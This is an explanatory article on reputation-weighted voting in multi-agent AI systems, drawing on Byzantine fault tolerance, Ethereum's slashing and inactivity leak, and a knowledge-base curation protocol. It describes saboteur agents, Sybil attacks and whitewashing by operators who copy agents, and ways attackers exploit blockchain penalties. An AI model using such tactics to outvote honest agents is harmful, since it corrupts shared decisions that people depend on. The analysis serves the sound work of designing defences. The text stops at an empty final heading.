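# Reputation-weighted voting among AI agents, and whether cheap copying defeats it

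## How groups of AI agents decide by voting, and what can go wrong

In reputation-weighted voting, each participant's vote counts for more or less depending on how that participant has behaved before. Designers of multi-agent AI systems have proposed it to shut out careless, broken or hostile agents. An AI agent here is a large language model together with software that runs it in a loop, in which the model plans a step and the software carries it out with a tool and returns the result to the model. The method's weakness is that software is easy to copy, so someone who loses one agent's vote may be able to return with a hundred copies that can each vote.

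*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out a protocol in which agents that look after a shared knowledge base propose entries, argue over them and then vote. For example, ten agents might vote on a false entry that needs six votes to pass. Seven of them judge it honestly, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. The other three are saboteurs that always vote to accept, so the entry passes if at least three of the honest agents are wrong. If the honest agents' mistakes are independent, that happens about 15 per cent of the time. With ten honest agents, the entry would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. Reputation weighting is appealing because, if it stripped the saboteurs of their votes, at least four of the seven remaining agents would have to be wrong for the entry to pass, and the rate would fall from 15 to about 3 per cent.

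### Why agents vote, and what a majority assumes

Organisations already use panels of AI models to check facts, review code and screen decisions, as Li and Hai (2026) note in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. A panel can vote or debate until it agrees, but much of the benefit of using several agents seems to come from the voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the effects of the two and found that simple majority voting accounts for most of the gain in multi-agent debate. Voting also keeps the agents' reasoning separate until the last step, so one mistaken agent cannot mislead the others. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found this protection valuable for smaller models, though larger ones generally did better when they had to reach a consensus.

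The classical argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists its assumptions: each voter picks exactly one of two alternatives, one of which is correct; all voters are equally competent and more likely to be right than wrong; and they vote independently, influenced neither by each other nor by any common outside factor. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd-numbered group is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows without limit.

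Majority voting improves accuracy considerably even in small groups. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 94 per cent of the time, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). Once the votes are counted, confidence in the majority depends only on its margin. If each adviser is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*d*). If the same fourteen advisers split 8–6, the probability that the majority is right is 84.5 per cent.

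The formula treats every vote in the margin as a separate piece of evidence. If three of the eight votes on the winning side came from one adviser entered three times, the true count is 6–6 and the result is no more reliable than a coin toss. The same holds if three advisers are formally separate but always give the same answer. Equal-weight majority voting therefore depends on each participant having only one vote and on participants making independent errors, and AI agents can easily break both conditions.

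### Byzantine agents and the one-third limit

In the knowledge-base example, each saboteur cast only one vote, and someone trustworthy counted the votes. Neither is guaranteed when agents send messages directly to one another. A Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different agents. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger. Some are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". The loyal generals could decide by majority vote only if they all counted the same votes, but a traitor can send "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another.

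With only three members, such a group cannot withstand even one traitor. Suppose a commander gives orders to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander's order, in which case Lieutenant 1 must attack, or the commander is the traitor and gave them different orders. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which is true and so must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who heard "retreat" from the commander must retreat. If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. No rule for exchanging more messages helps, because the traitor can keep the lie consistent.

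The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups. If some method let 3*f* generals reach agreement despite *f* traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating *f* of them. One traitor among the three would control at most *f* of the simulated generals, so the method would also work for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones. Lamport and colleagues also give an algorithm that works with exactly that number, so ten agents can tolerate three Byzantine ones.

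Unforgeable signatures remove this obstacle, since Lieutenant 2 can no longer misreport a signed order. But the result for signed messages assumes that a participant can detect a missing message, and on the internet a late message looks the same as one that nobody sent. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why the one-third limit returns under those conditions, even with signatures. Of *n* participants, *f* may be Byzantine and may never reply, so the group has to be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f*. However, the *f* who haven't replied may all be honest and slow, in which case all *f* Byzantine participants are among those who did reply. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which must outnumber the *f* dishonest ones, so *n* must exceed 3*f*. Ten agents that must tolerate three Byzantine ones decide on seven replies, of which at least four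 are honest. Nine agents would have to decide on six, which could be three honest replies and three false ones.

Protocols of this kind make a decision final only when a required share of the voting power, called a quorum, backs it. Here the quorum is seven agents out of ten. Any two groups of seven have at least four members in common. At most three of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. An honest agent does not sign two contrary decisions, so two such decisions cannot both become final.

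The one-third limit concerns only agreement, so seven honest agents can still all settle on the same false answer. The limit also does not apply to every vote. In Johnson's protocol, a separate orchestrating program controls the status of each entry and does not vote. With a trusted counter like that, no agent can show different votes to different others. The danger is then the one in the opening example, where bad votes and honest mistakes together make a majority.

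It is also unclear, according to *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), how the classical guarantees carry over to language-model agents. Castro and Liskov require participants that always produce the same result from the same starting point, but language-model agents can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Castro and Liskov also assume that failures are independent, which they say calls for different software, passwords and administrators on each machine. The impossibility argument does not depend on what the participants are made of, so the limit still applies, but it is uncertain whether a group of AI agents that stays within the limit will reach agreement.

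### From equal votes to weighted votes

Voting weight is how much one agent's vote counts in a shared decision. In the simplest systems, every agent has a weight of one. To exclude misbehaving agents, a system can instead base each agent's weight on a reputation score computed from its past conduct, so that the vote of an agent with a bad record counts for little or nothing. Some blockchain networks do something similar with money. Participants lock up a deposit that sets their voting weight, and the network destroys part of it if they provably break the rules, a penalty called slashing.

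When votes are weighted, a quorum is measured by its share of the total weight instead of by the number of agents. Two quorums that each hold more than two thirds of the total weight must overlap in more than one third of it, so the group is safe from conflicting decisions as long as Byzantine agents hold less than one third. Seven honest agents with full weight could tolerate thirty dishonest ones whose weights were close enough to zero. The scheme only works if a bad record stays attached to whoever earned it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a reputation system as infrastructure that depends on persistent identity to function.

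### Sybil attacks, and what copying an agent costs

In a Sybil attack, one party tries to gain influence by taking part under many identities. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on peer-to-peer networks, which guard against faulty computers by giving the same task to several of them. The name comes from the book *Sybil*, about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. The paper distinguishes an entity, the actual party, from an identity, which is all that others in the network can perceive. An identity can be just a number derived from a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

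A few extra identities are enough to overturn the ten-agent vote. Three Byzantine agents out of ten is the most the one-third limit allows. If their controller adds one more, four of the eleven agents are Byzantine, and tolerating four would take thirteen agents in total. With five extra identities, the controller has eight of the fifteen votes, a majority, and can pass any entry even if no honest agent makes a mistake.

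The other participants behind those identities are easy to create when they are AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into a language model, a planning module, a memory, tools, an interface to other agents and the surrounding runtime software, all of which are data or code. If the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it) holds the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its output, the operator can duplicate them by copying a file. If a commercial provider hosts the model, the operator can open another session without the weights. The prompt is text and the memory is a set of stored records, so both can be copied too. A copy starts with the original's skill and memories, and Reid and colleagues note that each running instance then behaves as a distinct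 entity with its own context.

A thousand agents that each read and judge an entry need roughly a thousand times as much computing as one, and Reid and colleagues list caps on resources and spending among the few measures that could contain an agent that replicates itself. A voting system might try to use this need for computing by making every voter prove that it controls its own computer. Douceur examined such tests and found that a party with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests come one after another instead of all at once, a single machine can pass any number of them, because it can finish one before starting the next. A vote is an even weaker test, because the operator can have one agent judge the entry once and send its answer under a thousand names.

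Copies of an agent that sign with the same key count as one identity and share one vote. To gain a second vote, the operator must register a copy as a new participant, and how hard that is depends on the voting system's rules. Where registration is open, identities can far outnumber the people behind them. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. Owning many agents is not an attack, but if such a platform gave each agent a vote, the result would be a poor measure of how many people supported it.

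### Three troubles that need different remedies

In a Sybil attack, one controller holds many identities at once, so their votes look independent but are not. The remedy is either to find out who controls each identity or to make the number of identities irrelevant to the outcome. Requiring a variety of models does not help, because the attacker can run five different models as easily as five copies of one.

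Whitewashing is when a punished agent returns under a new name. Unlike a Sybil attack, it requires only one identity at a time. Allowing each operator only one vote at once would stop the Sybil attack, but not whitewashing, unless the system also recorded which operator it had punished. Shame and the effort of starting over help discourage whitewashing in human communities. Johnson lists the minimal social consequences of a banned identity among the ways agents differ from human contributors.

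Honest agents can also make the same mistake because they share a model. Suppose that six of the seven honest agents in the knowledge-base example run on the same model, which has learned a wrong date. An entry with that date would get six of the ten votes even without the saboteurs. Identity checks would not reveal the problem, since the six agents may belong to six separate companies. Reputation can make the problem worse. In Johnson's scheme, an agent's score falls when it votes against the final decision, so the honest agent that knew the right date and voted against the entry would lose influence.

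It is easy to take votes away from three known saboteurs, but harder to exclude saboteurs when their operator can run thousands of copies, enter them as new participants and abandon each identity as its record goes bad, while the honest agents may themselves be copies of a few models. Whether reputation-weighted voting can still exclude misbehaving agents under those conditions depends on the weighting rule and what it assumes about who controls each vote.

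## How proof-of-stake networks cut the voting power of validators that break the rules

A blockchain is a shared ledger that grows in batches of entries called blocks, and the computers that maintain it have to agree on which blocks belong to it. Blockchain networks that use proof of stake set voting weight by deposit. Anyone who locks up a deposit, called a stake, can run a validator, a participant that votes on blocks. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) sets out a protocol for Ethereum, one of the largest proof-of-stake networks, in which each vote weighs as much as its validator's stake.

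Past good conduct adds nothing to that weight. A newcomer with 32 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) has as much weight as a validator that has voted correctly with 32 ETH for years, and an operator gains no weight by splitting the same stake among more validators. Misconduct can reduce a validator's weight, because the network can destroy the validator's stake or expel the validator.

### Why conflicting decisions expose a third of the stake

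Buterin and Griffith (2017), in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, proposed the rule Ethereum uses to make decisions final. Validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. Ethereum now has one checkpoint per 6.4-minute epoch, and every validator votes once per epoch. A vote names two checkpoints, an earlier source and a later target. If validators with at least two thirds of the stake cast the same vote and its source is already "justified", the target becomes justified too. A justified checkpoint becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake vote to link it to the very next checkpoint. *SoK* (2025), a survey of finality protocols, likens these steps to the "prepare" and "commit" stages of Castro and Liskov's protocol.

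Two such majorities must overlap, because their holdings add up to at least 4/3 of the total stake. Validators that are in both groups therefore hold at least 1/3 of it. With 100 units of stake, for example, two groups of 67 share at least 34. This minimum is the same whether those 34 units belong to one validator or to thirty.

In the ten-agent group described earlier, the overlap ensured that at least one honest agent took part in both decisions. On a proof-of-stake network, the overlap also identifies who is at fault, because every validator in it has signed both decisions. Buterin and Griffith therefore set two rules. A validator must not cast two different votes for targets at the same height, meaning the same position in the sequence of checkpoints. It also must not cast a vote that surrounds another of its votes, meaning one with an earlier source and a later target. Two signed votes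 are enough to prove either offence, so nobody has to judge whether the validator's choice was sensible.

Conflicting checkpoints can become final only if at least a third of the stake breaks one of these two rules. Suppose that checkpoints A and B are on different branches and both become final. If they have the same height, at least a third of the stake voted for two targets at that height and broke the first rule. Now suppose that B is higher. A is final because two thirds of the stake voted to link it to its immediate successor. If the chain of justified checkpoints leading to B includes one at the height of A or of A's successor, at least a third of the stake broke the first rule at that height. Otherwise, the chain must skip both heights with a link that starts below A and ends above A's successor. Two thirds of the stake voted for that link too, so at least a third cast both votes,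 one surrounding the other, and broke the second rule.

Buterin and Griffith call this property accountable safety. An attacker with more than a third of the stake can still finalise two conflicting histories, but the signed votes identify offenders who hold at least a third of the stake. Any validator can present the evidence. The deposit must still be there when the evidence arrives, so a validator that leaves has to wait before withdrawing it, and Buterin and Griffith suggested about four months. They also expect users to check the chain every month or two, because validators that have already withdrawn their deposits could sign a false version of the distant past without losing anything.

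### Ethereum's penalties, from missed votes to expulsion

A validator that misses a vote loses very little. According to *Beyond the Basics*, a guide from Figment, a company that runs validators for clients, a validator that misses a checkpoint vote or casts it late loses roughly the reward for casting it. A few such losses do not change the validator's voting weight, because Ethereum bases that weight on an "effective balance", which is the validator's balance rounded down and capped. Ethereum updates the effective balance only when the real balance has drifted far enough from it.

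Slashing applies to the two kinds of forbidden vote and to proposing two different blocks for the same slot, the 12-second period in which one validator may add a block. The penalty is the same whichever rule the validator broke, according to *Part 2* of Ben Edgington's technical handbook, eth2book. It consists of an immediate fine, a later fine that depends on how many others offended, and expulsion.

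Ethereum's immediate fine is now almost negligible. The *Electra* specification, which took effect with the Pectra upgrade in 2025, sets it at the validator's effective balance divided by 4,096, or about 0.0078 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH. The *Bellatrix* specification of 2022 divided the balance by 32, so the same validator lost 1 ETH. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* gives earlier values of 0.25 and 0.5 ETH, so the fine had risen steadily before Pectra cut it.

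Pectra also raised the largest possible effective balance from 32 to 2,048 ETH. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, a forum post on the proposal, notes that the immediate fine is proportional to effective balance. For a validator of the new maximum size, the fine for a single offence is now half an ETH, instead of the 64 ETH it would have been with the old divisor.

The later fine can take everything. For a validator with effective balance *b*, it is

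*b* × min(3*S*, *T*) / *T*

where *S* is the combined effective balance of all validators slashed in the last 8,192 epochs (about 36 days) and *T* is the total effective balance of active validators. If 1 per cent of the stake commits offences in that period, each offender loses 3 per cent of its effective balance. If 10 per cent does, each loses 30 per cent, and from one third upwards each loses all of it. One third is also the smallest share that can finalise two conflicting checkpoints, so the full penalty falls on exactly that attack.

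Ethereum normally charges this fine halfway through the offender's 36-day lock-up, so *S* covers about 18 days on either side of the slashing. Under Bellatrix, the software rounded the fine down to whole ETH, so a validator with 32 ETH paid nothing until validators holding about 1 per cent of the stake had been slashed. Electra's calculation removes most of that rounding.

This is much milder than Buterin and Griffith's original proposal, under which a validator lost its whole deposit for any violation. Operators sometimes break the rules by accident, for instance by running one validator's key on two machines, and an isolated accident now costs almost nothing. However, the formula treats a shared fault the same way as a conspiracy. If a bug in popular software made validators with a fifth of the stake sign conflicting votes, each would lose 60 per cent of its effective balance.

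Ethereum removes slashed validators through a queue that releases at most 256 ETH of stake per epoch, so a million ETH would take more than 17 days to leave. Until a slashed validator leaves, Ethereum ignores its votes but still counts its stake in the total used to calculate the two-thirds quorum.

A slashed validator can still be picked to propose a block, although the other validators treat its blocks as invalid. Ethereum's *Gloas* specification, a draft of the next upgrade, excludes slashed validators from selection. Sigma Prime, a team that maintains Ethereum software, agrees in *Glamsterdam EIP Preferences* that picking them serves no purpose, but considers the existing recovery mechanisms sufficient even for a mass slashing. The upgrade still had no date for the main network in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation*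 (2026).

### The inactivity leak

Slashing requires signed evidence of a violation, so it cannot punish validators that go offline. If more than a third of the stake goes offline, the remaining validators cannot reach the two-thirds majority needed to finalize new blocks. Buterin and Griffith proposed draining the deposits of absent validators until those still voting hold two thirds of the remaining stake, a mechanism they called the inactivity leak.

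Suppose validators holding 40 of every 100 units of stake are absent. The 60 units still voting need to be two thirds of the total, which happens when the total falls to 90. The absent validators must therefore lose a quarter of their stake, from 40 units to 30, which cuts their share of the total from 40 per cent to one third.

Ethereum starts the leak when more than four epochs pass without a final checkpoint. Each validator has an inactivity score, which rises by 4 for every epoch it misses and falls by 1 for every correct, timely vote. In each epoch that it misses, a validator with score *s* and effective balance *b* loses

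*s* × *b* / (4 × 2^24)

A validator that is absent throughout has a score of about 4*t* after *t* epochs, so its loss per epoch grows steadily and its total loss grows with the square of the time. Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2024), in *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS*, approximate the remaining stake as the starting stake times e^(−*t*²/2^25). By that formula, an absent validator loses about 3 per cent of its stake in 1,000 epochs (four and a half days) and a quarter in about 3,107 epochs, so in the 40 per cent example the network would go nearly two weeks without a final decision. After about three weeks, a validator that began with 32 ETH has lost nearly half its stake, and the network ejects it.

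The inactivity score is the closest thing Ethereum has to a reputation score. Ethereum's first version had no individual scores. According to eth2book, the leak rate depended only on how long the chain had gone without finality, so a validator that cast 90 per cent of its votes could still lose a tenth as much as one that never voted. With individual scores, a validator that votes at least 80 per cent of the time loses almost nothing, because four votes cancel one absence.

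When finality returns, all scores fall by an extra 16 points per epoch, but absent validators keep losing stake until their scores reach zero. Edgington explains that this is deliberate, because if the leak stopped when active validators held exactly two thirds of the stake, a few of them dropping out could halt finality again. The main network had its first inactivity leak in May 2023.

### Suspension and expulsion on Cosmos

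Cosmos, a family of networks built on shared software, suspends validators that miss too many blocks within a sliding window. According to the Cosmos documentation, a suspended or "jailed" validator loses its vote and possibly some stake, and after a set time its operator can send a message asking to return. A validator that signs conflicting votes is "tombstoned", or permanently banned.

Each network sets its own penalties. Celestia jails a validator for one minute if it is offline for more than a quarter of the last 5,000 blocks. Aura Network lists a ten-minute jail term for absence and a loss of 5 per cent of stake for double-signing.

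Unlike Ethereum, Cosmos does not increase a validator's fine when others offend at the same time. It also fines each validator only once for double-signing, however many conflicting votes are found. The documentation gives the example of an operator whose misconfigured signing device double-signs a series of old blocks.

Tombstoning bars only a validator's keys, so its operator can generate new keys for free and create another validator. But the new validator starts with almost no votes. Much of a Cosmos validator's voting weight can come from delegators, other holders who assign their stake to it and share its losses when the network slashes it. After a tombstoning, delegators have to withdraw or move their stake, and the operator has to persuade them to come back.

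### Reducing a vote or removing the voter

Cutting a validator's weight affects everyone else differently than removing the validator does. Suppose again that 40 of 100 units of stake stop voting, and that attackers hold 25 of the 60 still active.

| What happens to the silent 40 units | Total weight | Share still voting | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They still count towards the total | 100 | 60% | 25% |
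| They lose a quarter of their weight | 90 | 66.7% | 27.8% |
| They leave the total altogether | 60 | 100% | 41.7% |

The first row, where no quorum is possible, shows how Ethereum treats absent validators at the start of a leak and slashed validators waiting to leave. If the network slashed 40 per cent of the stake at once, the remaining validators could not finalise anything until the leak had sufficiently reduced the offenders' stake, which would take up to two weeks. A partial cut, as in the second row, leaves just enough votes for a quorum. Removing the silent validators makes a quorum easy to reach, which is the right outcome if they were the dangerous ones. If they were honest but disconnected, removing them leaves the attackers with well over a third of the votes, enough to block every decision.

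When a Cosmos validator is jailed, its voting power stops counting toward the total at once, and the next-largest candidate can take its place. However, the software checks for validators to jail at the start of each block, and a new block needs votes from more than two thirds of the voting power. Jailing can therefore remove validators that go offline one at a time, but if 40 per cent of the voting power went offline together, no new block would appear and nobody would be jailed. Ethereum avoids this deadlock because its chain keeps growing without finality, and the new blocks record which validators are still voting.

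### How attackers can exploit the leak

The leak applies equally to validators that have gone offline and to those cut off by a broken network. Buterin and Griffith acknowledged that if the network splits in two, each half will drain the voting power of the validators missing from it and eventually finalise its own branch, without anyone breaking a slashing rule. They suggested that each validator should then favour whichever finalised checkpoint it saw first.

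Pavloff and colleagues calculated that, with only honest validators, two conflicting branches become final after about 4,686 epochs, or three weeks. Attackers who can reach both halves of the network can speed this up by voting on both branches. If they hold 20 per cent of the stake and the honest validators split evenly, each branch has 60 per cent of the stake voting, as in the earlier example, and both become final after the same 3,107 epochs. If the attackers hold 33 per cent, this takes about two days. The network can slash them once the halves reconnect, but by then it has two final histories that the protocol cannot reconcile.

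Attackers can also avoid slashing by voting on one branch in even epochs and on the other in odd epochs. On each branch, they look like validators that miss every other epoch. With 33 per cent of the stake, they finalise both branches after 556 epochs, only about six hours later than if they voted on both in every epoch.

The same tactic can push the attackers' own share past one third. They alternate between the branches but hold back the consecutive votes that would finalise either one, so the leak continues. On each branch, the honest validators from the other side lose stake quickly, while the attackers lose it slowly because they vote half the time. Suppose the attackers start with 24.21 per cent of the stake. Pavloff and colleagues calculate that after 4,685 epochs the attackers still have 78 per cent of that, or 18.9 units out of the original 100. The honest validators on the branch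 still have 37.9 units. The network then ejects the honest validators it regards as absent, leaving the attackers with 18.9 units out of 56.8, or one third. The same happens on the other branch.

The figure of 24.21 per cent depends on two simplifications. Pavloff and colleagues assume that ejected validators leave immediately, which makes the attack look easier than it is, because under the Electra specification they join the same slow exit queue as slashed validators. They also penalise the attackers in every epoch, which makes the attack look harder, because Ethereum's penalty applies only in epochs that a validator misses. If attackers are penalised only for missed epochs and no validators leave, the same method gives a starting share of about 29 per cent and an attack lasting about a month. The weakness remains, but in a large network with a slow queue the attackers would probably need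 a starting share closer to 29 per cent than to 24.

Pavloff and colleagues consider these attacks unlikely in practice because they take so long. The network would have to stay split into nearly equal halves for weeks without operators repairing it. They also analyse an attack that needs no lasting split, in which attackers withhold votes and release them at chosen moments to make honest validators switch between branches. Attackers who start with just under a third of the stake could soon exceed a third this way. Those who start with less would have to sustain the attack for much longer, and even with a full third, the chance of sustaining it for 7,000 epochs is about 1 in 10^121.

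*A Game-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Blockchain's Robustness* (2024), a thesis on the same problem, also concludes that attackers can use the penalties to undermine the network's safety. It cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which Byzantine validators cause honest ones to incur the ordinary penalties for missed votes.

Ethereum partly protects against such tactics by paying no rewards for votes during a leak, so an attacker who forces others offline earns nothing by continuing to vote. However, Electra left the leak's formula unchanged, and Edgington describes a permanent split as an accepted outcome of the design if nobody can fix the problem within a few weeks. Developers are still testing the mechanism, and on Ethereum's *glamsterdam devnet 9*, a test network for the next upgrade, they plan to push participation below two thirds, hold the network in a leak and watch it recover.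 The same upgrade lets validators leave faster, which would help the network expel offenders but also bring the rules slightly closer to the immediate ejection in Pavloff and colleagues' calculation.

### Protocols that keep a record of behaviour

Some blockchain designs give weight to a participant's history. In RepuCoin, published in 2019, participants called miners build up reputation as they compete to add blocks by performing computations. According to *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), this reputation depends on the number of blocks a miner has created, how active it has been and how regularly it has contributed.

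In RepuCoin, a miner's reputation determines both whether it can vote and how much its vote counts. According to *Deconstructing Blockchains* (2019), the miners with the highest reputation form the voting group, and a decision needs enough votes as well as a majority of the group's combined weight. Because reputation takes time to build, someone who rents enough machines to dominate mining for a day gains little voting power. This protects against sudden attacks, but a patient attacker can still earn reputation like anyone else, although the cost rises as honest miners accumulate more. *Proof of Useful Attestation* reports no known use of RepuCoin on a live network and proposes a scheme in which voting weight comes from a validator's record of paid work for the network.

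In *Delegated Proof of Reputation* (2019), accounts vote for the delegates who run the network. Each account's voting weight is *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*U* + *w*₃*R*, where *P* measures its stake, *U* measures its use of computing resources, *R* is a rating based on its transactions, and the *w*s set how much each factor counts. An account with enough stake can therefore make up for a poor rating, unless the designers give stake a small coefficient.

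*PrestigeBFT* (2023) uses servers' behavioural records to help choose a leader, which coordinates decisions. A server that wants to lead must first complete a computing task, and the worse its record, the more work the task takes. Well-behaved servers therefore usually win, but a bad record does not make a server's vote count for less. In tests with several kinds of Byzantine failure, PrestigeBFT processed 24 per cent fewer transactions than normal, compared with a drop of 69 per cent for another protocol. The tests measured speed, so they show that a behavioural record can keep bad leaders from slowing a group down, but not that it can stop them from outvoting the others.

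## How a track record becomes voting weight among AI agents

Reputation systems for AI agents look for a pattern across many decisions, because a single vote to accept a false entry could be an honest mistake. In a proof-of-stake network, by contrast, two conflicting votes signed by the same validator prove that it broke the rules. After each decision, a reputation system records whether each agent did well or badly and updates its score. The system converts the scores into voting weights, adds up the weighted votes on the next question and compares the total with a threshold.

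### Keeping score

One well-established way to keep score is the Beta reputation formula, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002:

*r* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is one plus the number of good outcomes and *b* is one plus the number of bad ones. An agent without a record has *a* = *b* = 1 and a score of 0.5. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics: *r* is the agent's expected rate of good conduct given its record, assuming that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely beforehand.

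Johnson uses this formula in *Deliberative Curation*. The system adds one to *a* when the group accepts the agent's contribution or when the agent votes with the final decision. It adds one to *b* when the group rejects the contribution, when the agent votes against the final decision or when the agent receives a sanction. The group's own decisions thus stand in for the truth. An agent with three good and three bad outcomes might have this history:

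| Outcome | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Good | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Good | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Bad | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Good | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Bad | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Bad | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

Each new outcome moves the score less as the record grows. The first failure in the table lowers it by 0.15 and the last by 0.07. For an agent with 98 good outcomes and no bad ones, a single failure lowers the score only from 0.99 to 0.98, and the agent would have to fail 98 times in a row to return to 0.5. An agent could therefore behave well for a long time and then misbehave for just as long before losing its advantage.

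Johnson limits this by letting old evidence fade. The system multiplies both *a* and *b* by e^(−*δt*), where *t* is the time since the agent was last active and *δ* is the decay rate. Johnson sets *δ* to 0.01 per round, so evidence counts half as much after about 69 rounds. If an agent acts in every round, its score falls below 0.5 after 70 failures in a row, even if it had a perfect record of unlimited length.

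While an agent is idle, *a* and *b* shrink by the same factor, so its score stays the same but its next outcome changes the score more. Suppose an agent has *a* = 9 and *b* = 3, which gives a score of 0.75. A failure now would lower the score to 0.69. After 200 idle rounds, *a* is about 1.2 and *b* about 0.4, and the same failure would lower it to 0.46.

Decay also helps discredited agents. An agent with *a* = 3 and *b* = 9 has a score of 0.25. If it does nothing for 200 rounds and then makes one acceptable contribution, its score rises to 0.54. With faster decay, an agent that abuses earned trust loses its high score sooner, but a discredited agent also recovers sooner. Johnson does not claim that 0.01 is the best decay rate and leaves tests of other values to later work.

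### From a score to a decision

Johnson's voting weight combines the agent's own score with a measure of global trust, *t*, which a method called EigenTrust derives from how much other agents trust it, starting from a set of pre-trusted agents:

*w* = *γr* + (1 − *γ*)*t*

The constant *γ* sets the balance between the two. The protocol also caps each agent's weight so that no single agent can dominate a vote, and sets a minimum so that every agent that can still vote keeps some influence, however bad its record.

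Other designs let the weight reach zero. In *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds*, Huang, Liu and Shi (2026) consider devices, such as robots, that have to agree on a set of numbers. Each device measures how far each neighbour's numbers are from the median of all its neighbours' numbers and keeps a running total of these distances, discounting older ones. It then gives its neighbours weights that add up to one, assigning zero to any neighbour whose total is far above the rest. With the rule's sensitivity set to 1, three neighbours with totals of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 would receive weights of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.

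This method needs no advance estimate of how many neighbours are Byzantine, but Huang and colleagues assume that most of each honest device's neighbours are honest. Otherwise the Byzantine neighbours could set the median. The method also relies on a natural distance between answers, which exists for numbers but generally not for written judgements.

In Johnson's protocol, each reviewer votes +1 to accept an entry, −1 to reject it or 0 to abstain. The system multiplies each vote by the voter's weight and adds up the results. In the simulation, it accepted an entry if the total was at least 0.6 and rejected it if the total was −0.3 or less. At least three reviewers had to take part.

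Suppose five agents review a false entry. Three are honest, with a weight of 0.75 each, and two are saboteurs, with a weight of 0.25 each. The saboteurs vote to accept, and one honest agent mistakenly joins them. With equal votes, the entry would pass by three to two. With weighted votes, the total is 1.25 − 1.5 = −0.25, which is too close to zero to decide the outcome, so the entry goes to an arbiter. If two of the honest agents were wrong, the total would be +1.25 and the entry would pass despite the weighting.

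These thresholds are fixed numbers, whereas a proof-of-stake quorum is a share of the total weight. A lead of 0.6 is therefore enough whether five or fifty agents vote, but five reviewers with weights of 0.1 each could not accept anything even if they all agreed.

### The Deliberative Curation protocol

Most entries in Johnson's protocol should never reach a vote. A new entry becomes part of the knowledge base if no established agent objects within a set time, for example three hours for a routine topic and six for a sensitive one. Johnson favors this rule because it is quick and because it makes agents that approve everything harmless, since the system does not count approvals.

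An objection starts a formal review. Before voting opens, the reviewers can debate the entry for a limited time, and those who contribute meaningfully earn a small reputation bonus even if their side loses. The reviewers then vote, each giving a reason from a fixed list, such as "well-sourced" or "inaccurate". Votes stay hidden until voting closes, so no agent can copy another's vote.

An inconclusive vote goes to an arbiter, a trusted agent that rules on whether the process was fair, not whether the entry is true. If other agents contest that ruling, the protocol freezes the entry and a human decides.

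An agent's record also determines what it may do:

- A newcomer is an agent with fewer than a set number of interactions. It has the minimum weight, cannot review or dispute entries, and submits its own work to a queue with extra scrutiny.
- An established agent has enough interactions and a score above a first threshold. It can review entries and votes with its normal weight.
- A trusted agent has a score above a higher threshold. It can also dispute entries that the group has already accepted.

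A dispute goes to a new panel that excludes the original reviewers. The panel must have more reviewers than an ordinary vote and needs a larger margin to remove the entry. The disputer gains reputation if the panel removes the entry and loses some if the dispute was frivolous. If the entry survives, its contributor gets a bonus, which Johnson intends to encourage agents that might otherwise submit only bland, safe material. The protocol limits how often agents can dispute one entry and how many disputes one agent can file.

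The system also sanctions agents separately from their scores. An agent that breaks the rules first receives a warning, then faces limits on how often it can act, then loses privileges, and is finally banned. Coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system count much more heavily than poor content. Many agents keep no memory between sessions and may have no record of their sanctions, so the software has to enforce each restriction. At the higher levels, the system notifies the agent's operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

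Johnson treats broken agents differently from hostile ones. Random errors suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour bad entries suggest intent. A faulty agent goes into quarantine, where it has less voting weight and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Its penalties escalate only if its operator fails to repair it in time.

### What the simulation found

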